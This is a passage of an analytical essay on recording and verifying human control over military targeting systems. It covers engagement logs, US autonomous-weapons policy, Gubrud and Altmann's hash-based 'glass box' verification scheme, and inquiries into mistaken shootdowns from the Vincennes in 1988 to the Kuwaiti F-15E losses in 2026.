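Hardly any modern radar operator could pass this test, though, if it were taken literally. A radar receives faint echoes mixed with noise and reflections from waves, rain and land. Computers filter these signals, identify likely objects and join successive detections into a track before a symbol appears on the operator's screen. Large systems then combine the tracks with other data. DREV (1998), a Canadian defence research centre, planned to build a frigate's tactical picture by fusing all available data,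 and Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) describe radar operators who work through an interface to a system that processes vast amounts of information. More recent systems do even more of this processing. iHLS's *The Military Test that Tried AI Across Land, Sea, and Air* reports a British trial in which AI combined radar, infrared and optical data, partly so that commanders would not have to deal with the raw data.

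Giving operators the raw signal wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could interpret it unaided in the time available. Gubrud and Altmann allow an exception for defences against incoming projectiles when people are too slow to respond. But that exception doesn't cover firing at an unidentified aircraft with people on board, so their rule would in effect forbid firing at one on the basis of radar.

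A looser version would let operators rely on processing that makes an object visible, but not on processing that classifies it. They could use a track's height, speed and course, but not its "hostile" label. An assessor could test this by replaying engagements with the labels removed and asking the operator to identify each target and give reasons. Some radar operators would probably pass when an aircraft's behaviour and radio signals made its identity clear, but fail when the label had been their only reason to fire.

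Even with the label removed, the operator still depends on the tracking software. If the software joins the echoes of two aircraft into one track, the false track stays on the screen, and the operator may have no way to notice the error. The assessor would have to compare the track with the original detections, which the crew would rarely have had time to open.

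## What should be recorded, and how can the record be protected?

After an attack, an assessor can compare a track with the original radar detections only if the system stored them. The same is true of anything else the assessor might want to check, so armies have to decide in advance what their computers will keep. A useful engagement record covers what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, what each person saw and did, and what the weapon hit.

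In the fictional log below, a drone watches a truck, an operator called K. reviews the software's recommendation, and a commander called R. approves the strike. For each entry, the right-hand column lists what investigators could not establish if the system had failed to store it.

| Time | Entry | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:08 | Drone video shows a truck beside a shed | Whether the truck looked anything like a launcher |
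| 14:02:10 | Software version 4.2 labels the truck "rocket launcher", confidence 62% | Whether the software or a person made the first mistake |
| 14:02:11 | K.'s screen shows a red box and the label, but not the 62% | Whether K. knew how unsure the software was |
| 14:02:39 | K. enlarges the picture for six seconds, then forwards the target | Whether K. did anything except forward it |
| 14:03:05 | Estimate of civilian deaths: none, from an image taken at 13:20 | How old the information behind the estimate was |
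| 14:03:20 | Drone video shows a minibus stopping beside the truck; R.'s screen shows a map | Whether R. could have seen the minibus |
| 14:03:31 | R. approves the strike with a personal key | Who answers for the approval |
| 14:03:49 | The missile leaves the drone | How long R. had to change the order |
| 14:04:12 | The missile destroys the truck and the minibus | Whether the result matched the estimate |

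An incomplete record can point investigators to the wrong person. Suppose the system kept the drone video but not the screens. The video shows the minibus arriving 11 seconds before the approval, so R. looks reckless. If the system kept R.'s screen but not the video, R. looks blameless and nobody asks why the commander had only a map. Investigators need both records to see that the information existed but never reached the person who needed it.

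The version number lets investigators run the same software on the same video again, provided they also know its settings. A rerun of Lavender, for example, would reveal little without the threshold in force that day. The log should include recommendations that people rejected, so that investigators can calculate a rejection rate. For an autonomous weapon, the log should start with who ordered the activation, within what limits, and what that person knew about civilians in the area.

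### What American rules require

Published American policy requires much less than this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023 version) covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. It also adopts the Pentagon's principle that military AI should be "traceable", which means that staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Staff could use these records to trace a weapon back to its designers, but not to trace a burning minibus back to R.

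The directive requires officials to document a finding that a weapon needs no senior review, and to collect data on weapons after the first operational tests, as the Pentagon's test director decides. It doesn't require a log of each attack, although other orders may. It also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, but these are meant to keep intruders out of the weapon, not to stop an army from altering its own files.

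The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in 2017, came slightly closer to requiring a record than the 2023 version does. It required the operator's interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status", while the 2023 text calls for "transparent" feedback. A clear status light would be transparent even if the system kept no record of what it showed.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Tan described the update as still pending in late July.

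Other Pentagon guidance only encourages monitoring. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain their answers. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction.

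MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records could help investigators find out how a targeting program came to contain a fault, but they don't cover what happened when someone used the program in an attack.

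The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require engagement records that cover target selection data, decision logic and operator actions and are "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". The records would also identify the accountable commander. Before the Pentagon fielded a system, senior officials would have to verify that it had secure logging. However, weapons that can only work semi-autonomously would be exempt from this review, including many of those whose operators approve a machine's suggestions. The bill regulates weapon systems, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers separate targeting software such as Maven.

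Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that similarly requires records of target selection data and logic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a House text that expressly covers systems for "target development" and "engagement recommendation". Combining the Senate's record-keeping requirement with the House's wider scope would nearly cover the fictional log.

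### How the glass box works

A complete log is of little use to outsiders if the army can edit it after a strike goes wrong. They need a tamper-evident record, one in which they can detect any later change. Gubrud and Altmann designed such a scheme in 2013 to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They concluded that inspectors could not establish in advance that an armed drone would never choose its own targets. The same aircraft can work with or without a human order, and armies would not let foreigners read its software and could load a different version after inspectors left. However, inspectors could check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack.

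The scheme relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character hash beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct a long video from its hash or, in practice, make a different video with the same hash. An inspector who holds only the hash can therefore recognise the original file months later without having seen it before.

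The scheme works as follows:

1. An operator at a control console selects a target and orders the attack. The console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander. Those codes might sit in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. A device in the console records a hash of this file and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
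3. Another glass box, on the drone, detects the firing and records the time, along with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the drone's box. Their presence there shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The state keeps the files.
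6. If inspectors later suspect that the drone chose its own target, they ask for the file, calculate its hash and compare it with the one they hold. They also check that the order came before the firing.

In the fictional strike, the console's box would seal its file at 14:03:31 and the drone's box would record the firing at 14:03:49. If R.'s superiors later replaced the map in the screen recording, the file would no longer match its hash.

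*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2014) suggests adding a quota of random checks to the checks on suspicious attacks. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives more practical details. Inspectors could download the hashes remotely from a national server. They would ask for the files only when the contents could no longer affect the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. They might become suspicious if a weapon reacted too fast for a person, or if a swarm split into more groups than the army plausibly had operators to control. Eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann writes that the boxes still need to be developed and tested, and that cheating still needs systematic study.

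### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the file has not changed since the box recorded its hash. If the clocks were right, the times also show that the console issued an order before the weapon fired. Only 18 seconds separate the two events in the fictional strike, so a console clock running 20 seconds fast would make a lawful order appear to come after the weapon fired. A slow clock could hide the fact that an order came too late. The boxes therefore need clocks that the army can't adjust. They also need to resist tampering by the army, which holds them unsupervised between inspections. Frequent remote downloads would leave less time for tampering.

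| Event | What the inspectors learn |
|---|---|
| The army edits the video after the strike | The file doesn't match its hash |
| The army deletes the file | A file existed, but its contents are unknown |
| The drone fires before the order | The times are in the wrong sequence, if both clocks are right |
| The operator approves without examining the target | Nothing from the hashes, and perhaps little from the video |
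| The console receives false sensor data | Nothing, because the box seals the false data |
| A drone without a glass box makes the attack | Nothing |

An operator who pressed "fire" whenever a light came on, without thinking about the decision, would still produce a valid set of hashes. The video of hands and screen would help a little, for example by showing that the operator had turned away. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that even proving who gave a command is difficult.

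False input is a problem because a hash protects false data as well as it protects accurate data. But an army would have to fake the data before the box sealed it, when it didn't yet know that the strike would go wrong. The scheme is therefore better at preventing cover-ups than at exposing fraud planned in advance. It would also miss many honest mistakes, because the sealed file starts just before the operator selects a target. If an analyst had labelled a school as a barracks years earlier, the file would show the label but not where it came from.

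Random checks help only with attacks that left a hash. If 1% of the sealed files are missing or altered, asking for 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. An attack by an unregistered drone isn't on the list, so random checks can't find it. Inspectors would have to start from the place that was hit and ask the state for the matching file. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of violations, which could help inspectors identify such places.

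The scheme has a more serious gap for decision-support systems, because it puts the boxes on remotely operated weapons and their consoles. When a crewed jet bombed a house because Lavender had marked the man inside, a glass box in the cockpit would have proved that a pilot released the bomb, which nobody disputes. A useful box would have to be at the analyst's workstation and seal every answer, including refusals. This wouldn't be technically difficult, but it would give inspectors evidence about how an army makes its target lists, which the army will guard more closely than the time of a missile launch.

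Defences that fire automatically raise a different problem, because one order to switch to automatic mode would precede every shot for hours, and each shot would therefore pass the timing test. Altmann leaves how to treat such defences for further study. The problem would become more common if armies used more such systems. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. Such a system could produce a long log with no human entries.

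### Lost links and cheap drones

If an enemy jams the radio link just after R. gives the order, the drone still fires at the target R. chose. But the console's hash never arrives, so the drone's box looks as it would after an autonomous attack. The console could avoid this by sending the hash with the order instead of after the firing, so that the drone carries proof of its instructions. Schiff's bill would allow a drone that had lost contact to attack only targets that an operator had already selected, and the drone would need a stored record of the selection to show that it had followed this rule.

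Drones that explode on their targets destroy their boxes. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before it hits, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. This saves most of the data but removes the independent check, since the state's station now holds both the data and the hashes. If the link fails in the last seconds, the final images are also lost, and they might have shown a child walking into view.

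Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, partly because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. That is plausible for a large aircraft that returns to base. But suppose an army uses a million disposable drones a year, each costing $500, and a glass box costs $50. The boxes would add 10% to the price, or $50 million a year. If an inspector needed ten minutes to check and register each drone, that would take about 167,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 100 full-time inspectors.

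A rich country could afford this, but its army would object to delaying deliveries to the front while inspectors checked the crates. A cheaper version would put boxes only in the consoles, which operators reuse. Inspectors would then have to rely on the state for the time of firing, so they could no longer check independently that the order came before the firing.

### Storage and secrecy

Storing the files would cost little if they were short. Five minutes of two video streams, at 5 megabits a second each, take up 375 megabytes. At 1,000 attacks a day, that comes to about 137 terabytes a year, which fits on seven large hard drives. The year's hashes would add less than 12 megabytes. The cost would rise steeply if the record included the surveillance that led to each attack. A week of video from one camera takes up 378 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the five-minute file. An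 army could reduce the cost by keeping only the parts that analysts opened, but investigators could not then see what the analysts had overlooked.

The short files are so cheap to store that cost is a poor reason to delete them. Altmann's delay of about a year may suit inspectors, but a family can sue much later, and once the army has deleted a file, the hash proves only that the file existed. A sensible rule would set a minimum retention period of many years and forbid deletion of any file that was the subject of a complaint. Over such periods, inspectors would also need to replace ageing hashes with new ones before anyone could make two different files with the same hash. Researchers have known how to do this for MD5, an older hash function, since 2004. An army with two such files could seal one and produce the other later.

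The inspectors' database would hold the time of each order as well as its hash. Anyone who stole it could learn how often an army attacked and when, and perhaps from which base. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The box could hide the times by including them in the sealed files and giving inspectors only the hashes, but inspectors would then find it harder to spot suspicious patterns.

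They also want states to be able to reveal selected details of an attack. A single hash can't support this, because removing a secret part of the file changes the hash just as a forgery would. The box would have to hash each part separately. The army could then show R.'s order and keep the quality of its cameras secret, but it could also withhold the video of the minibus. The rules would have to specify which parts a state must always produce. Armed forces are likely to resist any long list. NDTV reports that the Pentagon has not released even its unclassified revised targeting doctrine, and that the latest public version dates from 2018.

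## What have recorded data shown after air-defence shootdowns?

Air-defence crews often have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and their radars and computers can record much of what happens in that time. After a mistaken shootdown, investigators can compare these recordings with what the crew remembers, if whoever holds them releases them.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight it shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew mistook the plane for an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew from the same airfield. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988)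 contains his findings and his superiors' comments on them.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, stored its radar tracks on magnetic tape, along with the coded replies that aircraft transponders send when queried by radio. Fogarty compared a Navy laboratory's analysis of the tapes with the crew's testimony. Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | On the tapes | Among the crew |
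|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off 47 miles away, sending the code 6760 | The crew start to track it |
| 06:50 | It climbs past 6,000 feet, still sending only 6760 | A supervisor sees a military code and announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | It passes 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 06:52 | It passes about 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire; one operator later recalls a descent |
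| 06:53:31 | It reaches 11,400 feet | The crew's spoken altitude reports are still correct |
| 06:54:05 | It is above 12,300 feet and climbing | The captain, told that it is descending and speeding up, turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | It is at 12,950 feet, 10 miles away | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet | One operator later recalls 7,000 feet |

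The tapes contain two separate measurements of the climb, one from the ship's radar and one from the airliner's own transponder. A fault in one would not have produced the same error in the other. Sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the airliner never descended and never left its air corridor.

The crew believed that the airliner had sent a military code. The supervisor probably remembered a real code but attributed it to the wrong aircraft. He selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the console kept sending queries towards the airfield for almost 90 seconds because an operator had to redirect them by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered with code 1100, which the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes show no such code for the airliner because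 the system stored only replies that it had matched to a track.

The reported descent is harder to explain. It came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept calling out updates to the senior officers although his own screen showed the correct altitude. Fogarty suggested that he or his listeners had confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested that he expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation. Three other crew members supported his account, but they may have got the idea from him.

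One crew member wrongly recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. That altitude was from 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the aircraft was falling towards the sea.

The tapes also contain a possible source for the wrong speed. The Vincennes's computers first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131 to match the Sides. At 06:51 a British warship used 4474 for a friendly attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up the airliner by its old number would have seen data for a different aircraft. A minute later, someone at a fire-control console on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots, but after the attack the Vincennes reported its speed as 445. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over 4131 because no two aircraft had shared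 that number, but this does not rule out a mix-up over 4474.

### What the Vincennes did not record

Nobody can check that possibility, because the ship did not record the internal circuit over which the crew reported the altitude. That circuit is not among the taped ones that Fogarty lists. Investigators know the airliner's altitude almost second by second, but they have to rely on the crew's memories for what the captain heard about it. Interviews began three days after the shootdown, when the crew already knew that they had destroyed an airliner.

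The Navy also could not extract data from the displays that the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer used, so nobody could reconstruct what these three decision-makers did at their consoles. The tapes do show another officer, who was carrying out the decision, pressing "engage" while the system repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon first.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and was directing a gun battle at the same time. Fogarty found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and pointed out that the air-warfare adviser could have disproved it by looking at the console in front of him. Admiral William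 Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone probably would not have decided the matter, since the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. All three had the same tapes, but the tapes could not show what Rogers would have done with a correct report.

The inquiry put most of the blame on mistakes made under stress. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported this conclusion from leaks before the Pentagon released the findings. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design made these mistakes easier to make. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, and the supervisor's console did not automatically direct its queries at the aircraft he had selected. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and doing more work on how the system presents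 information when time is short.

No one was left with a formal penalty. Crist had given one officer an administrative censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn, according to an official US Department of Defense document. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately checking the information he gave the captain.

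Critics had reasons to distrust the American military's inquiry into itself. The Pentagon's first account was badly wrong. Crowe had said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted each claim with Fogarty's findings. The declassified report also confirms that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, although its crew had said in one radio warning that the ship was in international waters. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, argued publicly in 1989 that the cruiser's crew had wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do. The tapes cannot confirm or refute his claim about motives. But the Navy had to contradict its own story because of them, which is a good reason to trust its findings on the flight path more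 than its verdict on blame.

An auditor with a checklist might have approved of how the Vincennes handled the attack. Rogers got his superior's agreement, the crew broadcast repeated warnings, and he let the aircraft come closer than the distance at which he had planned to fire. When an officer told him that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. This shows that he heard the doubt, but not that he considered it. The warnings are also weak evidence, because Fogarty thought that the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

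The frigate Sides offers a rough comparison. Its crew tracked the same aircraft during the same minutes, and an officer judged it no threat, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew turned its attention elsewhere only seconds before the Vincennes fired. This suggests the available information was enough for a better decision, but the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not flying straight at it.

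### Patriot batteries in 2003

In 1988, the Vincennes's computer had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew misreported it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft because their computers had classified the aircraft as missiles.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarises the inquiry into the deaths of its pilot and navigator. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told the House of Commons that the battery had identified the plane as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its self-defence rules.

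The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working. Neither the crew nor the Patriot battery knew about the fault, so the crew had no reason to warn anyone that the battery might not recognise the aircraft as friendly. The inquiry also faulted Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the battery crew's training. The battery was not connected to the wider network, which might have corrected its error.

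A Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both losses. It found that one aircraft had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile, but that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. The full report is classified, and only a summary is public.

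The Defense Science Board describes a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

Even very reliable software will make dangerous mistakes when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. If each of 60 batteries observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. With an error rate of one in a million, the batteries would report two or three false missiles alongside nine real ones, so more than a fifth of the alarms would be false. The actual count was similar, as the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine enemy missiles. An operator who knew only that the software was wrong once in a million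 observations would trust each alarm far too much.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the friend-or-foe equipment, whose poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises. Most of its criticism therefore concerns decisions that other people made long before the crews fired, and an approval log from either night would not have recorded those decisions.

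### Flight 752 and the missing Iranian evidence

Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's forces were on alert after firing missiles at American troops in Iraq. Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed human error in their final report, published in March 2021. In their account, the missile unit had moved and its crew had not realigned it properly, so the airliner appeared on the operator's screen to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without an answer.

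If this is true, the operator had a misleading display and no authorisation. The launcher's alignment data and the recordings from its communication network could test both claims, but Iran holds them. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, formed its own forensic team to examine public sources and classified intelligence. In the Government of Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team concludes that Iran's report "falls well short" of a credible explanation.

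The Canadian team accepted part of Iran's account. SooToday's *Reckless acts and omissions by Iran caused deadly Flight 752 crash* quotes its finding that misalignment was likely a factor, alongside "numerous command and control failures". The team also found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. Canada had strong reasons to look for a worse explanation, so its agreement on these points makes them more believable. Its harsher conclusions need more caution because they rest on classified evidence that outsiders cannot read.

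The main disagreement is about how far up the chain of command the explanation should go. A misaligned launcher may explain why one operator misjudged where a plane came from, but not why commanders expected him to sort airliners from missiles near a busy airport, why the authorities left the airspace open, or how one person could fire without permission. According to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*, the team complained that Iran had refused to analyse the military failings behind the attack. Iran had also bulldozed the crash site and kept Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from examining it fully.

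In the report's conclusion, the Government of Canada acknowledges that the team could not fill some gaps because only Iran had full access to the evidence, the witnesses and the people responsible. If inspectors had held a hash of the unit's data from that night, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, Iran could not have changed the alignment settings or removed a message without being detected.

### MH17 without the launcher's records

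On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators had no data from the launcher, but the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon from bow-tie-shaped metal fragments in the wreckage and in the bodies of the cockpit crew, which matched a warhead used on Buk missiles. The cockpit voice recorder had also recorded the explosion, which helped investigators locate it just outside the cockpit.

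A separate criminal investigation, led by the Netherlands, used photographs, videos and intercepted phone calls to trace the launcher to a Russian air-defence brigade, though Russia denies responsibility. In 2022, a Dutch court used evidence from the investigation to convict three men for their part in the attack, but none of them had operated the launcher.

The investigators could not identify the crew or establish why they fired. The crew probably thought they were shooting at a Ukrainian military aircraft, since armed groups in the area had shot down several that summer. A Buk launcher can fire using its own radar, without the separate search radar and command vehicle that give its crew a wider view of the airspace. The crew may have seen only a single unidentified dot, or they may have ignored a warning about airliners. These would be very different failures of control, but the fragments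 in the wreckage would be the same in both cases.

### Two recent cases of friendly fire

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired on two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets. It destroyed one, whose two airmen ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the destroyed jet, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking the ships.

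The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of errors that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, quoted by Janes, mentions too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong. On the Vincennes, an officer did mention a possible airliner, but not in a way that made anyone stop and check.

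Unlike Fogarty, the Gettysburg investigators also criticised the captain's judgement. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". A senior official said the Navy had taken action over all the operators involved, which could mean anything from requalifying for a post to proceedings under military law. He said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Outsiders therefore know that the Navy faulted the captain and the preparation he and his crew had received, but not how it divided responsibility between the two.

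Much less is public about the three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Britzky, Regan and colleagues (2026) report in *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* that, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the US Congressional Research Service still listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire.

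Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* attributes all three losses to the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, whereas the official phrase "air defences" suggests a missile battery. According to the Romanian report, which relays unnamed sources from the Wall Street Journal, Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar, and the pilot fired three missiles.

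Investigators would need different records depending on whether a battery or a pilot shot down the jets. For a battery, they would need its radar tracks, classification rules and console records. For a pilot, they would need the cockpit video, the radio traffic and the instructions from the ground, and they would have to ask whether he had made three decisions or one. If he had examined each aircraft before firing, he had three chances to recognise an American jet. If controllers had already declared the whole group hostile, he may have fired all three missiles relying only on their classification.

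### Who held the data and who took the blame

| Case | Who held the weapon's records | Where the findings placed most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | United States | Crew errors under stress; some improvements to displays |
| Patriot, 2003 | United States | Classification criteria, identification equipment, procedures and training |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran | Iran: human error; Canada: failures of command as well |
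| MH17, 2014 | Unknown; never produced | The weapon and the unit that supplied it |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | United States | The captain's decision, training and poor coordination |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Probably Kuwait | No published findings |

The state that fired usually held the best evidence and decided how much of it to release. Without that evidence, investigators could still identify the weapon from its debris, as they did with MH17, but they had little information about what the operator saw. To assess human control, an outside body therefore needs recordings of the operator's screens and the crew's internal conversations more than further evidence about the aircraft, because it can often establish the aircraft's movements from other radars and the wreckage.

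When memory and data conflicted on the Vincennes, the data were right about the aircraft, but investigators still needed the testimony. Without the supervisor's memory of a military code, they would not have known to look for a console that was still querying the airfield. His memory also helped them explain an innocent mistake that could otherwise have looked like an invention. It makes sense to take speed, height and time from the recordings, and to use testimony to find out what people thought those facts meant.

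Who gets the blame depends partly on how far back an inquiry looks. An inquiry into the last five minutes will mostly find mistakes by the people in the room, while one that goes back several years will find untrained crews, bad displays and known faults that nobody fixed. Both sets of findings can be correct. A commander may need to remove a careless officer, but the risk remains if the next officer gets the same console and training.

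These inquiries also all followed disasters, so it is hard to know how unusual each crew's behaviour was. Perhaps officers on the Vincennes routinely accepted spoken altitudes without checking them, and had been lucky until then. Tapes of encounters in which the crew tracked an airliner and let it pass could have shown whether they did. A navy could review a random sample of such encounters and compare what the crew reported aloud with what their consoles displayed.

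The Vincennes crew should have relied more on their computer, which had the correct altitude, while the Patriot crews should have relied less on theirs. A rule requiring more human involvement would have helped in Kuwait and Iraq, but not necessarily in the Gulf, where people were involved at every step. In each case, someone needed to check the claim that made the aircraft look hostile against an independent source. On the Vincennes, that source was the altitude on a screen within reach of the officer who needed it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no such source, and its battery was cut off from the network that might have supplied one.

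## What do civilian harm investigations show about human judgement?

A navy that shoots down an airliner soon learns that it has killed civilians. When a missile hits a house or a car, the force that fired it may not know or accept that it killed civilians, so an inquiry into the human decision may never begin.

### From a report of harm to a finding

The American procedure has five broad stages:

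1. **Intake.** A command learns of possible harm from its own video, a news report, an aid group or a relative of the dead.
2. **Credibility test.** Staff search the strike logs for an attack at that time and place, then compare the report with video and intelligence. They accept it if an American attack more likely than not harmed civilians.
3. **Formal inquiry.** In serious cases, a commander appoints an officer to interview the people involved and find out what went wrong.
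4. **Findings.** The commander accepts or rejects the officer's conclusions and decides on payments, retraining or punishment.
5. **Publication.** The command releases a redacted report, a line in a list of incidents, or nothing.

In the first two stages, staff check only whether harm occurred and who caused it. If they reject a report at the second stage, nobody questions the person who approved the attack.

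Analysts also carry out a battle damage assessment to determine what the weapon did to its target. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) describes three phases. The first two establish basics such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. This phase can uncover a wrong label in a database, but it does not by itself determine who was at fault.

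### Instruction 3000.17 after the staff cuts

The Pentagon's policy on civilian harm is Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023. It sets common rules for all commands on reducing the risk to civilians before an attack and on assessing and responding to reports of harm afterwards. It grew out of a 2022 action plan, which also created specialist posts at the commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

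The instruction still applied in May 2026, but few people remained to carry it out. The Pentagon's inspector general found that meetings had stopped, staff had left or changed jobs, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the department therefore "may not comply" with the instruction, which federal law requires it to have. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm.

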